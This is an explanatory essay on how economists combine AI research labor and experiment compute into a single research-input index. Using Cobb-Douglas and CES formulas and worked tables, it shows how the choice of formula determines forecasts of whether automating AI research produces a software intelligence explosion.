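# Combining research labor and experiment compute into one measure of AI research input

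## What the index is for

AI research uses people who think and write code, AI systems that do a growing share of the same work, and computing power for testing ideas. A research input index combines these into one number, R, much as economic statisticians combine workers and machines into one measure of production inputs. Economists who model AI progress need such a number to estimate, for example, how much faster a laboratory's algorithms would improve if its research labor grew a hundredfold overnight while its supply of chips stayed the same.

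Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, an essay for the research institute Epoch AI, consider a more extreme case, with a million AI systems that each surpass the best human researchers. They find that experts disagree sharply about what would happen. Some expect a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms make for better AI researchers, who find still better algorithms, and progress keeps accelerating on the same hardware. Others expect a scarce input, most often computing power, to stop this feedback loop. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show with a formal model that the outcome depends heavily on how easily labor can replace computing power in research. The formula for R determines how easily it can, so much of the argument depends on which formula is chosen.

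### Labor and three uses of compute

In a typical project at a laboratory that trains language models, a researcher suspects that the training text contains too many near-duplicate web pages, and that a stricter filter would let a model learn as much from less text. She sketches a test and has AI coding agents write five versions of the filter and the scripts to compare them. The laboratory trains sixty small models, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered, and she goes through the results with two colleagues. Months later, the laboratory uses the best filter for its next flagship model, which trains for weeks on tens of thousands of chips.

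Research labor (L) is the combined work of the researcher, her colleagues and the coding agents. The chips that run the agents provide inference compute for research, which counts as labor. The sixty small models use experiment compute (K), the computing power used to test ideas. The flagship model uses final training compute, which turns finished ideas into a product and is not counted in R.

Public estimates suggest that final training runs use less research compute than experiments do. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 10% of its research and development compute on final training runs in 2024 and 90% on experiments, where "experiments" covers all training that did not directly shape the weights of a public product. They also cite estimates of similar ratios for Chinese companies and for the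 OLMo 3 family of language models. They found no spending data for inference compute, but they quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Because OpenAI gave no starting level, the figure doesn't show how much labor the company gained, but it makes a sudden hundredfold rise in labor a less far-fetched premise.

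To add people and machines together, modelers count both in researcher-equivalents. Whitfill and Wu suppose an AI that can fully replace a human researcher and write

L = H + A × K_inf / c

where H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is inference compute, c is the compute needed to run one such AI researcher at the starting level of efficiency, and A is algorithmic efficiency. A laboratory with 1,000 people and enough inference compute for 99,000 AI researchers has 100,000 researcher-equivalents, a hundred times its human staff. If its algorithms then become twice as efficient, the same chips run 198,000 AI researchers. Labor has nearly doubled although nobody has hired anyone or bought a chip, and this is the feedback on which the intelligence explosion argument rests.

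Counting AI labor in researcher-equivalents treats research labor as a single quantity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that, if this were right, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead splits research into tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which it cannot yet do at any price. Researcher-equivalents are therefore more reliable for an AI that can do a researcher's whole job than for one that writes the scripts and leaves the choice of experiment to somebody else.

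### The law of motion

R matters because of the equation it enters. In the symbols of Whitfill and Wu, with R for their function of compute and labor,

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × R^λ

The left side is the rate of algorithmic improvement, meaning how much A rises per unit of time. The constant θ sets the scale. The equation is based on a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, and most work on this question uses some version of it.

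A, algorithmic efficiency, is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If this year's methods match last year's results with half the compute, A has doubled. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites OpenAI's finding that the compute needed to train an image recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. For language models, Cunningham and colleagues give a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, using as the standard the performance that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, reached in initial training. "Algorithms" is used loosely here to cover model architectures, training methods, data selection and nearly everything else apart from hardware. The measure misses part of what people mean by progress, because when a system does something no earlier system could do, there is no earlier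 compute figure to compare with.

The exponent φ describes what past progress does to the next step. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the proportional growth rate, θ × A^(φ−1) × R^λ. If φ equals 1, a constant research input yields constant percentage growth. If φ is below 1, ideas are getting harder to find, in the sense that each further percentage gain takes more research than the last. Take φ = 0.5 and let A quadruple. The absolute rate of improvement doubles, but A is now four times as large, so the percentage growth rate has halved, and R^λ must double to restore it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors put this exponent well below 1, and studies of software find that past progress alone does not make AI research accelerate either. (Tadepalli and several others write the exponent as 1 − β, so that a larger β means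 ideas get harder to find more quickly.)

λ is about working in parallel. Two teams may test the same filter without knowing it, or a team may start on a question that another will have settled by Friday. With λ = 1 nothing goes to waste and doubling R doubles the rate of improvement; with λ = 0.5 doubling R raises it by only about 41%. Modelers usually assume that λ is at most 1, though Ho and Whitfill remark that some earlier statistical estimates came out above it, which they take as a sign of how poorly the data pin down the separate exponents.

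Now go back to the laboratory whose labor grew a hundredfold overnight. By morning neither θ nor A has changed, so both cancel when one divides the new rate of improvement by the old:

speed-up = (R after / R before)^λ

If R rises tenfold, the laboratory's algorithms improve ten times as fast when λ is 1 and about three times as fast when λ is 0.5. The size of the increase in R comes from the formula that combines L and K, not from the law of motion, and the proposed formulas give very different figures.

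The index is also used to estimate how productive past research has been. When A grows at a steady percentage rate, the law of motion implies that λ/(1 − φ) equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. Economists call this ratio the returns to research. If it is 2, efficiency has doubled twice for each doubling of research input. For the same growth in A, a slower-growing index gives a higher ratio, which makes research look more productive. Anyone who chooses a formula for R to forecast future progress is therefore also making an assumption about how productive research has been so far.

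Two cautions apply whichever formula is used. First, Ho and Whitfill note that Jones built his model for whole economies, in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year, while an intelligence explosion would increase the inputs by orders of magnitude within a few years. The law of motion also has no hard limit on parallel work. If R grew without bound, A would jump immediately, whereas real experiments take time to finish and some discoveries have to wait for others. Second, using a single R assumes that every input interacts with existing algorithms in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this, but accept the assumption because it lets them use the record of human research to predict what AI research will do.

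### Elasticities and returns to scale

An output elasticity, or weight, is the percentage rise in R from a 1% rise in one input while the other stays the same. If labor's output elasticity is 0.4, then 1% more labor raises R by about 0.4%. The figure holds for small changes around a given mix of inputs, but a laboratory with a hundred times the labor has a very different mix. How much the weight changes with the mix depends on the elasticity of substitution.

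The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how readily one input replaces the other. Whitfill and Wu use prices to estimate it. A laboratory minimizing the cost of a given amount of research will use more compute per researcher when wages rise relative to the price of compute, and σ is the percentage increase in compute per researcher for each 1% rise in this relative wage. If the relative wage doubles, compute per researcher rises by about 41% with σ = 0.5, doubles with σ = 1, and quadruples with σ = 2. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

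σ could plausibly be high or low. More thinking can reduce the need for experiments, which raises σ, because careful researchers choose better experiments, design them well and learn from small runs what others would learn from large ones. But someone must eventually test the ideas, and if the decisive tests need a lot of computing power, extra researchers end up waiting for chips, which would keep σ low.

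Constant returns to scale means that doubling both inputs doubles R. Cunningham and colleagues explain that this assumption doesn't restrict the model's predictions, because R is an index with no natural unit and affects progress only through R^λ. For example, if an index S rises by a factor of only 2^0.8 when both inputs double, then R = S^(1/0.8) has constant returns. S^λ becomes R^(0.8λ), so the predictions are the same, and the smaller exponent accounts for the loss from scale. The convention is also convenient because it makes the output elasticities of labor and compute add up to 1.

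### The two formulas

The Cobb-Douglas formula is

R = K^γ × L^(1−γ)

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the output elasticity of experiment compute, and 1 − γ is the output elasticity of labor. These weights stay the same whatever the mix of inputs, and the elasticity of substitution is always 1.

Cobb-Douglas belongs to a larger family, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formulas:

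R = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Some papers report the exponent ρ and others report σ. Either can be calculated from the other, since ρ = (σ − 1)/σ and σ = 1/(1 − ρ). A ρ of −0.4 is a σ of about 0.71, and a ρ of −0.2 is a σ of about 0.83. As ρ approaches 0, the formula approaches Cobb-Douglas. At ρ = 1, labor and compute replace each other at a fixed rate. As ρ falls toward minus infinity, σ approaches 0 and R comes to depend only on the scarcer input, so adding more of the other does not increase R.

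γ is a slipperier quantity in the CES formula than in Cobb-Douglas. The output elasticity of labor is now

(1 − γ) × L^ρ / [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]

which equals 1 − γ only when K and L are equal. Modelers therefore usually choose units in which today's labor and today's experiment compute both equal 1, and γ is then compute's weight today. From that point on, if the inputs are complements, labor loses weight as it becomes abundant: with γ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, a hundredfold rise in labor cuts its output elasticity from 0.5 to about 0.14. With any negative ρ and a fixed stock of chips, R also has a ceiling that no amount of labor can lift.

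### Who uses which formula

The simplest choice is to count labor alone. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, measures effort by the number of human researchers in its report on the automation of AI research, and Tadepalli uses the growth of laboratory staff. Ho and Whitfill describe compute alone as a limiting case, noting that R ends up proportional to experiment compute if growth needs both inputs and only labor keeps growing. Their baseline is Cobb-Douglas with fixed weights, with about two thirds of the weight on compute.

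Researchers who prefer a CES formula with complements disagree about how strong the complementarity is. Epoch AI researchers have argued for taking strong complementarity seriously, citing an estimate of σ = 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes their argument and responds that complementarity in AI research is probably weak, with ρ most likely between −0.2 and 0. Cunningham and colleagues don't commit to a value of σ, and they weight the growth of each input by its share of research spending.

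## What each formula says when AI multiplies labor

In the overnight case, research labor grows a hundredfold and experiment compute stays the same. How far R rises depends on how easily labor replaces compute and on the weights of the two inputs before the increase. A fair comparison of the formulas has to start them all from the same weights, which takes some care with CES.

### Fixing a base point

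Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and 10,000 chips for experiments, with γ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4. Labor's output elasticity is then 0.72. If the chips are instead counted in racks of a hundred, K is 100 rather than 10,000. With γ still at 0.5, labor's output elasticity drops to 0.28, although the laboratory owns the same machines. So we can't tell from γ how much compute matters without knowing the units.

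Cantore and Levine (2011), in *Getting Normalization Right*, describe the same problem in models of whole economies. They call the share parameters of a CES formula "dimensional constants" and compare them to the constant in Newton's law of gravitation, whose numerical value depends on the units of mass, distance and time. In 1961 Kenneth Arrow and colleagues estimated a capital parameter of 0.481 for American output between 1929 and 1949, which is valid only when labor is measured in person-years and capital in millions of 1939 dollars. Cobb-Douglas avoids the problem because changing units multiplies R by a constant and leaves the weights unchanged.

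Economists solve it by normalization, which Embrey (2019) describes as selecting a suitable unit for each input. With today as the base point, write L0, K0 and R0 for today's values, and l = L/L0 and k = K/K0. The labor term in the CES bracket, (1 − γ) × L^ρ, equals (1 − γ) × L0^ρ × l^ρ. Dividing by the value of the whole bracket today turns (1 − γ) × L0^ρ into labor's output elasticity today, s_L. Compute's term works the same way and gives s_K, so

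R/R0 = [s_L × l^ρ + s_K × k^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The two shares add up to 1, and they stay the same whether one counts chips or racks and whichever ρ one tries. With γ fixed at 0.5 instead, moving from ρ = −0.4 to ρ = −0.2 in the laboratory with 10,000 chips would have lowered labor's starting weight from 0.72 to 0.61, so the comparison would have mixed the effect of changing ρ with the effect of changing the weight. Cantore and Levine give this as a main reason to normalize.

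### Ten times and a hundred times the labor

Suppose labor and compute start with equal weights, s_L = s_K = 0.5, and experiment compute stays fixed, so k = 1. If labor rises a hundredfold and ρ = −0.2, then l^ρ = 100^(−0.2), or about 0.398. The bracket is 0.5 × 0.398 + 0.5 = 0.699, and raising it to the power 1/ρ = −5 gives about 6.0. The other entries follow the same way.

Research input relative to today (R/R0), by arithmetic from the normalized formula, with experiment compute fixed and equal starting weights:

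| Formula | σ | Labor ×2 | Labor ×10 | Labor ×100 | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CES, ρ = −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| CES, ρ = −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| CES, ρ = 0.61 | 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 35 | no ceiling |
| Perfect substitutes | infinite | 1.5 | 5.5 | 50.5 | no ceiling |

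Under fixed proportions, each researcher needs a set amount of compute and can do nothing useful without it. Whitfill and Wu estimated the σ of 2.58 from staff and compute figures for four AI laboratories. The entries are increases in R, and algorithms speed up by the same factor only when λ is 1.

Leaving fixed proportions aside, the formulas barely differ when labor doubles, and for a 10% rise in labor they all give an increase in R of between 4.8% and 5%. This is because they share the same starting weights, so they have the same slope at the base point. For moderate changes, a standard approximation to the normalized formula is

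ln(R/R0) ≈ s_L × ln l + ½ × ρ × s_L × s_K × (ln l)²

The first term is Cobb-Douglas. The second contains everything that ρ adds. It grows with the square of ln l, so it is tiny for small increases in labor and large for big ones. When l rises from 2 to 100, ln l grows almost sevenfold and the second term grows about 44-fold.

This makes ρ hard to estimate from data. Forethought notes that estimates from the wider economy often rely on settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold. For a twofold increase, ρ = −0.4 gives 1.38 and Cobb-Douglas gives 1.41, a gap of about 2% that errors in the data could easily hide. For a hundredfold increase, ρ = −0.4 gives 3.9 and Cobb-Douglas gives 10.

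The point at which the gap starts to matter is partly subjective. Forethought judges that the choice between ρ = −0.2 and Cobb-Douglas makes no big difference while total research labor is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution. This seems right near the bottom of that range, but it seems to understate the difference near the top. With 1,000 times the labor, R rises about 10-fold at ρ = −0.2 and 32-fold under Cobb-Douglas, so if λ = 1, work that takes a year at ρ = −0.2 takes about four months under Cobb-Douglas.

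The formulas can also be used to find how much labor a given speed-up requires. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) defines an intelligence explosion as advances that would otherwise take years arriving in months or less. Suppose the target is a year's progress every month, a twelvefold speed-up, with λ = 1 and equal weights. If labor and compute are perfect substitutes, this requires 23 times the labor. It requires about 31 times at σ = 2.58, 144 times under Cobb-Douglas, and roughly 2,100 times at ρ = −0.2. At ρ = −0.4, no amount of labor is enough.

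These results hold only if the AI workers do not take chips away from experiments. If the laboratory runs its new workers on half of its experiment chips, k falls to 0.5. The hundredfold rise in labor then yields 7.1 instead of 10 under Cobb-Douglas, and 2.1 instead of 3.9 at ρ = −0.4. The proportional loss is larger when labor and compute are complements because experiments are already the scarce input.

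### The ceiling for complements

When ρ is negative, l^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows. Labor's term drops out of the bracket and leaves s_K × k^ρ. With k = 1,

highest possible R/R0 = s_K^(1/ρ)

With equal weights, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, at ρ = −0.4 and 0.5^(−5), or 32, at ρ = −0.2. Forethought reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15 and calculates that these imply a ceiling of between about 2 and 100.

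The amount of labor needed to approach the ceiling matters as well as the ceiling's height. At ρ = −0.4, R reaches half its ceiling when labor rises only about 17-fold. At ρ = −0.2, reaching half the ceiling takes nearly 14,000 times the labor, so a laboratory could enormously expand its AI workforce several times before the limit of 32 had much effect on R.

The ceiling is very sensitive to compute's starting share, which Forethought sets at one half throughout and describes as less important than ρ for its purposes. If the share starts at two thirds instead, the ceiling falls from 5.7 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4 and from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2. The top of the range that Forethought derives from economists' estimates falls from about 100 to 15.

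The share matters below the ceiling too. Cobb-Douglas with two thirds of the weight on compute turns a hundredfold rise in labor into a 4.6-fold rise in R, less than the 6.0-fold rise from the ρ = −0.2 formula with equal weights, even though Cobb-Douglas is supposed to be more optimistic. Agreeing on σ is therefore not enough to agree on the speed-up, and people who disagree about σ may still get the same number.

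### When progress becomes explosive

So far labor has risen once, by assumption. In a software intelligence explosion it rises because algorithms improve, and the question is whether each improvement brings the next one sooner. Whitfill and Wu hold human staff, inference compute and experiment compute constant and put their equation for labor into the law of motion:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × R(K, H + A × K_inf / c)^λ

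Only A changes on the right-hand side. What remains is to work out how quickly that side grows as A grows.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) gives a general test for whether A reaches infinity in a finite time. If dA/dt = f(A), then gaining a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the total time is the integral of 1/f(A) from today's A to infinity. If the integral is finite, A reaches infinity at a definite date. For a power law, where f(A) is a constant times A^r, the integral is finite exactly when r is above 1. At r = 1 growth is exponential, and below 1 it is slower than exponential.

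The size of r also determines how soon the curve becomes vertical. If A starts growing at a rate g, this happens after 1/((r − 1) × g). At a continuous starting rate of 100% a year, that is ten years for r = 1.1 and two years for r = 1.5.

The remaining step is to find r for each kind of formula. Once A is large, AI systems supply nearly all the labor, so L grows in proportion to A.

Under Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1), R grows as A^(1−γ) because K is constant, and R^λ grows as A^((1−γ)λ). Multiplying by the A^φ already in the equation adds the exponents, and growth is explosive if

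φ + (1 − γ) × λ > 1

With σ above 1, ρ is positive. The labor term in the CES bracket grows without limit while the compute term stands still, so eventually R is simply proportional to L, and hence to A. Compute's weight drops out and the condition becomes

φ + λ > 1

With σ below 1, R approaches its ceiling. From then on R^λ is a constant, the only growing term left on the right is A^φ, and the condition is

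φ > 1

This last condition assumes that better algorithms do not make experiments cheaper; if they do, the condition is easier to meet.

For example, with φ = 0.7, λ = 0.8 and equal weights, the sum is 1.5 for substitutes, 1.1 for Cobb-Douglas and 0.7 for complements, so the first two explode and the third does not. If compute has two thirds of the weight, the Cobb-Douglas sum falls to 0.97 and it no longer explodes. In terms of the returns to research, λ/(1 − φ), substitutes explode when the value is above 1. Cobb-Douglas needs a value above 2 with equal weights, or above 3 if compute has two thirds of the weight.

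Whitfill and Wu consider φ > 1 fairly implausible because it would allow a fixed number of human researchers to set off an explosion without any AI help. They conclude that an explosion on fixed hardware is plausible if σ is above 1 and implausible if σ is below 1.

This is correct about the very long run, but the long run may be very far off. If σ is 0.99, there is no explosion under the third condition, yet with equal weights the ceiling is 2^99 times today's research input, a number with 30 digits. Physical limits or the end of useful ideas would stop progress long before research input reached that ceiling.

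A more useful test for a given moment replaces (1 − γ) in the Cobb-Douglas condition with labor's current weight, which falls as labor becomes abundant. In the illustration, progress accelerates while labor's weight is above 0.375. The weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.375 once labor has grown about 3.6-fold at ρ = −0.4, or about 13-fold at ρ = −0.2. The acceleration before that point is mild. Even at ρ = −0.2, the percentage growth rate of A peaks only about 13% above its level when the feedback began. A larger φ or a heavier weight on labor would make the acceleration stronger and longer.

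Ord has a different reservation, which applies even when r is above 1. Each trip around the feedback loop takes time, because somebody has to build and test the improved system before it can do research. If this time has a fixed minimum, no real curve can become vertical, however large each improvement is. He also points out that the power-law form excludes f(A) = A × log(A), which makes growth faster than exponential forever without reaching infinity at any finite date. So the three conditions are better evidence on whether progress speeds up than on whether it approaches a singularity.

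### When AI can do only some of the tasks

A hundredfold rise in labor may not be possible. Cunningham and colleagues treat human labor as a possible bottleneck, separate from experiment compute, because AI agents may be able to help with only some parts of research. Tadepalli has a formula for how much this matters.

In his split of research into tasks, AI can do a share α and only people can do the rest. Let H be the number of human researchers (he writes L) and X the AI labor, in researcher-equivalents. While AI labor is plentiful, all the people work on the human-only tasks, which gives each of those tasks H/(1 − α) of labor. Each automated task gets X/α. The tasks are complements, and a CES formula combines them:

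total labor = [α × (X/α)^ρ + (1 − α) × (H/(1 − α))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here σ and ρ describe how well one research task can make up for another, not how well labor can replace experiments. Because 1 − ρ = 1/σ, the formula simplifies to

total labor = [α^(1/σ) × X^ρ + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Each newly automated task shifts weight from people to AI, so the coefficients in this formula change, whereas γ was constant in the earlier CES formula. The formula holds as long as α is below X/(H + X). Above that point, each automated task gets so little AI labor that people return to some of them, and total labor is H + X.

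Now let X grow without limit. Since ρ is negative, the AI term vanishes, and what is left is

highest possible total labor = H × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli's baseline for σ is 0.61, which he takes from an economic model of AI automation by Epoch AI. With half of all tasks automated, the cap is 2^(1/0.39), or about 5.9 times the human staff. Ten AI researcher-equivalents per person give a multiple of 4.3 and a hundred give 5.5, so the first ten provide most of the benefit.

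Part of that 5.9 comes from people putting twice the effort into the half of the tasks that isn't automated. If tasks had to advance in strict proportion (σ = 0), the cap would be exactly 2. The rest comes from doing far more of the automated tasks, which partly makes up for scarce human work on the others. Nobody knows how much it can make up for in AI research. Tadepalli lets σ range from 0 to 0.83, which gives a cap at half automation of between 2 and 59.

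Automating more tasks increases total labor much more than adding AI workers does. With a hundred AI researcher-equivalents per person, raising α from 50% to 90% increases the multiple from 5.5 to 68. At σ = 0.61, total labor cannot rise tenfold until AI can do about 59% of the tasks, or a hundredfold until it can do about 83%.

Tadepalli's tasks are complements, yet his model allows an explosion, because progress keeps raising the cap. He assumes that the human-only share 1 − α shrinks as A^(−μ), which makes the cap grow as A^(μ/(1−σ)), and that AI labor per chip grows as A^η. Total labor ends up growing at the slower of these two rates. An explosion therefore needs both

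λ × η > 1 − φ and λ × μ / (1 − σ) > 1 − φ

If η is 1, the left-hand condition is the same as φ + λ > 1, Whitfill and Wu's condition for substitutes. The right-hand condition is new and requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough.

Each condition holds when the ratio of its left side to 1 − φ exceeds 1. Tadepalli uses data on recent AI progress to estimate an efficiency ratio of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and a task ratio of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. He warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, since the inputs are noisy and come from different periods.

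Compute in this model means the inference compute that runs AI workers. Tadepalli says the model leaves out experiment compute, so his formula gives only a figure for research labor, which still has to go into one of the formulas for R. If half the tasks are automated and AI workers are unlimited, labor is 5.9 times its human-only level. With experiment compute fixed and equal starting weights, R then rises 2.4-fold under Cobb-Douglas and 2.1-fold at ρ = −0.4.

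## Using researchers alone or compute alone

The simplest research input index counts only one input, which is researchers for some modelers and experiment compute for others. Every laboratory uses both, but there is a reasonable argument for counting only one. A laboratory that raises more money usually hires more people and buys more chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, find it plausible that labor and compute grow at similar rates because the same investment process drives both. If they grow at the same rate, it makes no difference which one a modeler counts.

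### The equal-growth result

If research labor and experiment compute both double in a year, then under constant returns to scale, research input R also doubles, whatever the weights or the elasticity of substitution σ. This holds for Cobb-Douglas and CES formulas. It also holds for an index that weights growth by cost shares, because the weighted average of two equal growth rates is the same rate.

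When the two rates differ, R grows at a weighted average of them:

growth of R = s_L × g_L + s_K × g_K

Here g_L and g_K are the growth rates of labor and compute in log points a year, and s_L and s_K are their current output elasticities. Because the elasticities add up to 1, a modeler who counts only labor gets the growth of R wrong by s_K × (g_K − g_L). If the elasticities are equal and labor grows by 0.8 while compute grows by 1.0, R grows by 0.9 and the error is 0.1, which is small compared with most other errors in this field. The shortcut is therefore reasonable for measuring research input over a period when the inputs grew at similar rates, and the modeler doesn't have to estimate σ or find a price for compute.

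### Counting only researchers

People usually count researchers to estimate the returns to research, which Forethought's report on the automation of AI research calls r. If r is above 1, each doubling of software takes less than twice as much research as the one before. If the workforce of AI researchers also doubles whenever software does, each doubling of software will take less time than the last.

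One of Forethought's headcount-based estimates covers computer algorithms in general, for which the median improvement in efficiency was 28% a year on problems with large datasets. American employment in programming jobs grew about 12-fold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of computer science degrees grew 20- to 25-fold. Forethought takes both to mean growth of roughly 7% a year and divides 28 by 7 to get an r of about 4. It warns readers to be especially cautious about this figure. Besides the problems with using degrees to measure research, the calculation leaves out how much faster computers became over those 44 years.

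Forethought cites an Epoch AI analysis of image recognition, also based on the number of researchers, with a median r of 1.4 and a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought's best guess for AI software as a whole is an r between 1 and 4, after allowing for kinds of progress that these efficiency measures miss.

Tadepalli does a similar calculation with more recent data from AI laboratories. He divides an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 log points a year by a staff growth rate of 0.86 (about 2.4-fold a year) to get an efficiency ratio of 1.07. The staff growth rate is the average of Ho and Whitfill's figure of 0.85 for OpenAI and a figure of 0.88 from Epoch AI data on headcount at AI laboratories since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

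The 0.86 depends on two simplifications, the first safer than the second. First, Tadepalli uses human staff to represent all research labor because AI supplied only a small share of it in the period he studies. That seems fair for most of the period. Second, he leaves out experiment compute. He doesn't claim that staff growth is a good proxy for experiment compute, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks to an intelligence explosion. His simulations, 49% of which produce an explosion, therefore don't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop one.

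Experiment compute affects Tadepalli's results in one place, the upper end of his range for research input growth. That figure, 1.15 log points a year, comes from a formula that puts about two thirds of the weight on compute. Dividing 0.92 by 1.15 gives a ratio of 0.80 instead of 1.07, which matters because the ratio has to exceed 1.

Even without compute, it isn't obvious which people to count. Whitfill and colleagues cite Epoch AI data in which OpenAI's staff grew 1.6-fold a year, or 0.47 log points, and using that rate would raise Tadepalli's ratio to almost 2. Tadepalli mentions that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by about 23% a year, which would raise it to 4.4. Both rates are below the bottom of his range, 0.64. He finds that knowing research input growth exactly would remove 11% of the uncertainty about an explosion, but that share would probably be larger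 if his range included these rates.

### Counting only compute

Whitfill and colleagues count only compute because they ask a different question, namely how much AI progress would slow if compute growth slowed. They measure progress by time horizon, a metric developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task.

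In the law of motion, they replace R with experiment compute:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × K^λ

If K grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of K. Whitfill and colleagues argue that the growth rate of A gets close to this level within months, because compute is growing so fast. They also assume that an AI model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by A, and that training compute and experiment compute grow in proportion. Because time horizons and compute have both grown steadily in the past, these assumptions imply that halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. When they apply their economic model to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, AI reaches a one-month time horizon in 2033, compared with 2029 if the earlier trend continues.

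They leave labor out because they find it plausible that compute is the main bottleneck in AI research, and because this assumption makes the link between compute and time horizons much simpler. They acknowledge that their model therefore rules out a software-only explosion by assumption, since no amount of AI labor can speed up progress if labor never limits it. They say the model is accurate only if compute is the bottleneck, or otherwise only until such an explosion begins.

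The paper's experiment does not test this assumption. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share nearly the same algorithms. Time horizons rose with training compute along an approximately straight line when both were on logarithmic scales. After allowing for differences in level between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation. This supports their separate assumption about how training compute affects time horizons. But because the algorithms were nearly fixed, the experiment can't show whether chips or people were responsible for improving them.

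In an appendix, they add labor through a Cobb-Douglas formula. If labor and compute slow together, the original result is unchanged, as the equal-growth result implies. If compute growth halves while staff growth continues, time horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small partly because training compute raises time horizons directly, whatever happens to algorithms, and partly because staff grew much more slowly than compute.

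Two inputs to the 45% are questionable. The calculation gives labor a weight of 0.67 and cites Ho and Whitfill, but they give two thirds to compute. Giving labor only one third would move the result closer to 50%. The staff growth of 1.6-fold a year is also well below the rate Tadepalli uses, and faster growth would move the result further from 50%. The two changes roughly offset each other, so the conclusion probably still holds. For a slowdown in compute while people still do most of the research, counting compute alone seems a decent approximation.

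### Why neither works for automation

Automation stops research labor and compute from growing together, because AI systems can multiply labor in months, while new chips and data centers take much longer to arrive. In the overnight case, where only labor grows, R rises a hundredfold if we count labor alone and doesn't rise if we count compute alone. The hundredfold rise is about twice what we would get if labor and compute were perfect substitutes with equal starting weights.

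If researchers and compute have always grown together, past data can't show which one is the right measure of research input. Suppose a laboratory's staff and experiment chips both doubled every year for seven years, and the efficiency of its algorithms also doubled every year. A modeler would find that r is 1 and that the model fits perfectly, whether they counted staff or chips. Using either input alone is therefore harmless for describing this past, but the data can't show what happens when only one input grows.

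The choice of input can matter a lot, as an example from Forethought shows. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. The same chips then run two AI researchers, who need three papers for the next doubling. After that, the chips run four researchers, who need 4.5 papers to double it again. Forethought assumes that output depends only on the number of AI researchers. The other two rows of the table below use the same numbers of papers but change how output depends on labor and on a fixed stock of experiment chips.

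Months needed for each doubling of software efficiency, by arithmetic from Forethought's example:

| Research input | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor alone | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.13 |
| Cobb-Douglas, equal weights | 2.00 | 2.12 | 2.25 |
| Compute alone | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.50 |

In the first row, the doublings come faster and faster, and the whole infinite series would take eight months. In the second, two researchers write only 1.41 papers a month between them because they share the same experiment chips, and progress gradually slows. Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in all three rows. (The example assumes that better software does not make experiments cheaper, which would help the second and third rows.)

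The same problem affects the interpretation of r. Even if labor and compute grew at the same rate in the past, so that counting researchers gives the correct r, the threshold for an explosion depends on the model. With experiment compute fixed, r must exceed 2 or 3 under Cobb-Douglas, depending on compute's weight, but only 1 in a model with labor alone. Tadepalli's 1.07 is just above the labor-only threshold and well below the others. If compute grew faster than labor, counting only researchers also makes r too high, so both errors make an explosion look more likely.

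Forethought notes that all of its evidence comes from a period of growing computing power, so much of the progress it attributes to researchers may have depended on that growth. It therefore lowers its best guess for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2 when hardware is held constant. Halving r and requiring the result to exceed 1 is equivalent to requiring the original r to exceed 2, which is the Cobb-Douglas condition with equal weights. Almost all of the original range favored an explosion, but the adjusted range includes a substantial chance that progress slows down.

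Part of this adjustment accounts for an effect that no index of labor and compute would capture. Forethought suggests that each increase in hardware may have made new kinds of algorithms useful, giving researchers new easy discoveries at every scale. With fixed hardware, those discoveries would run out, and r would fall even if the modeler had weighted labor and compute correctly.

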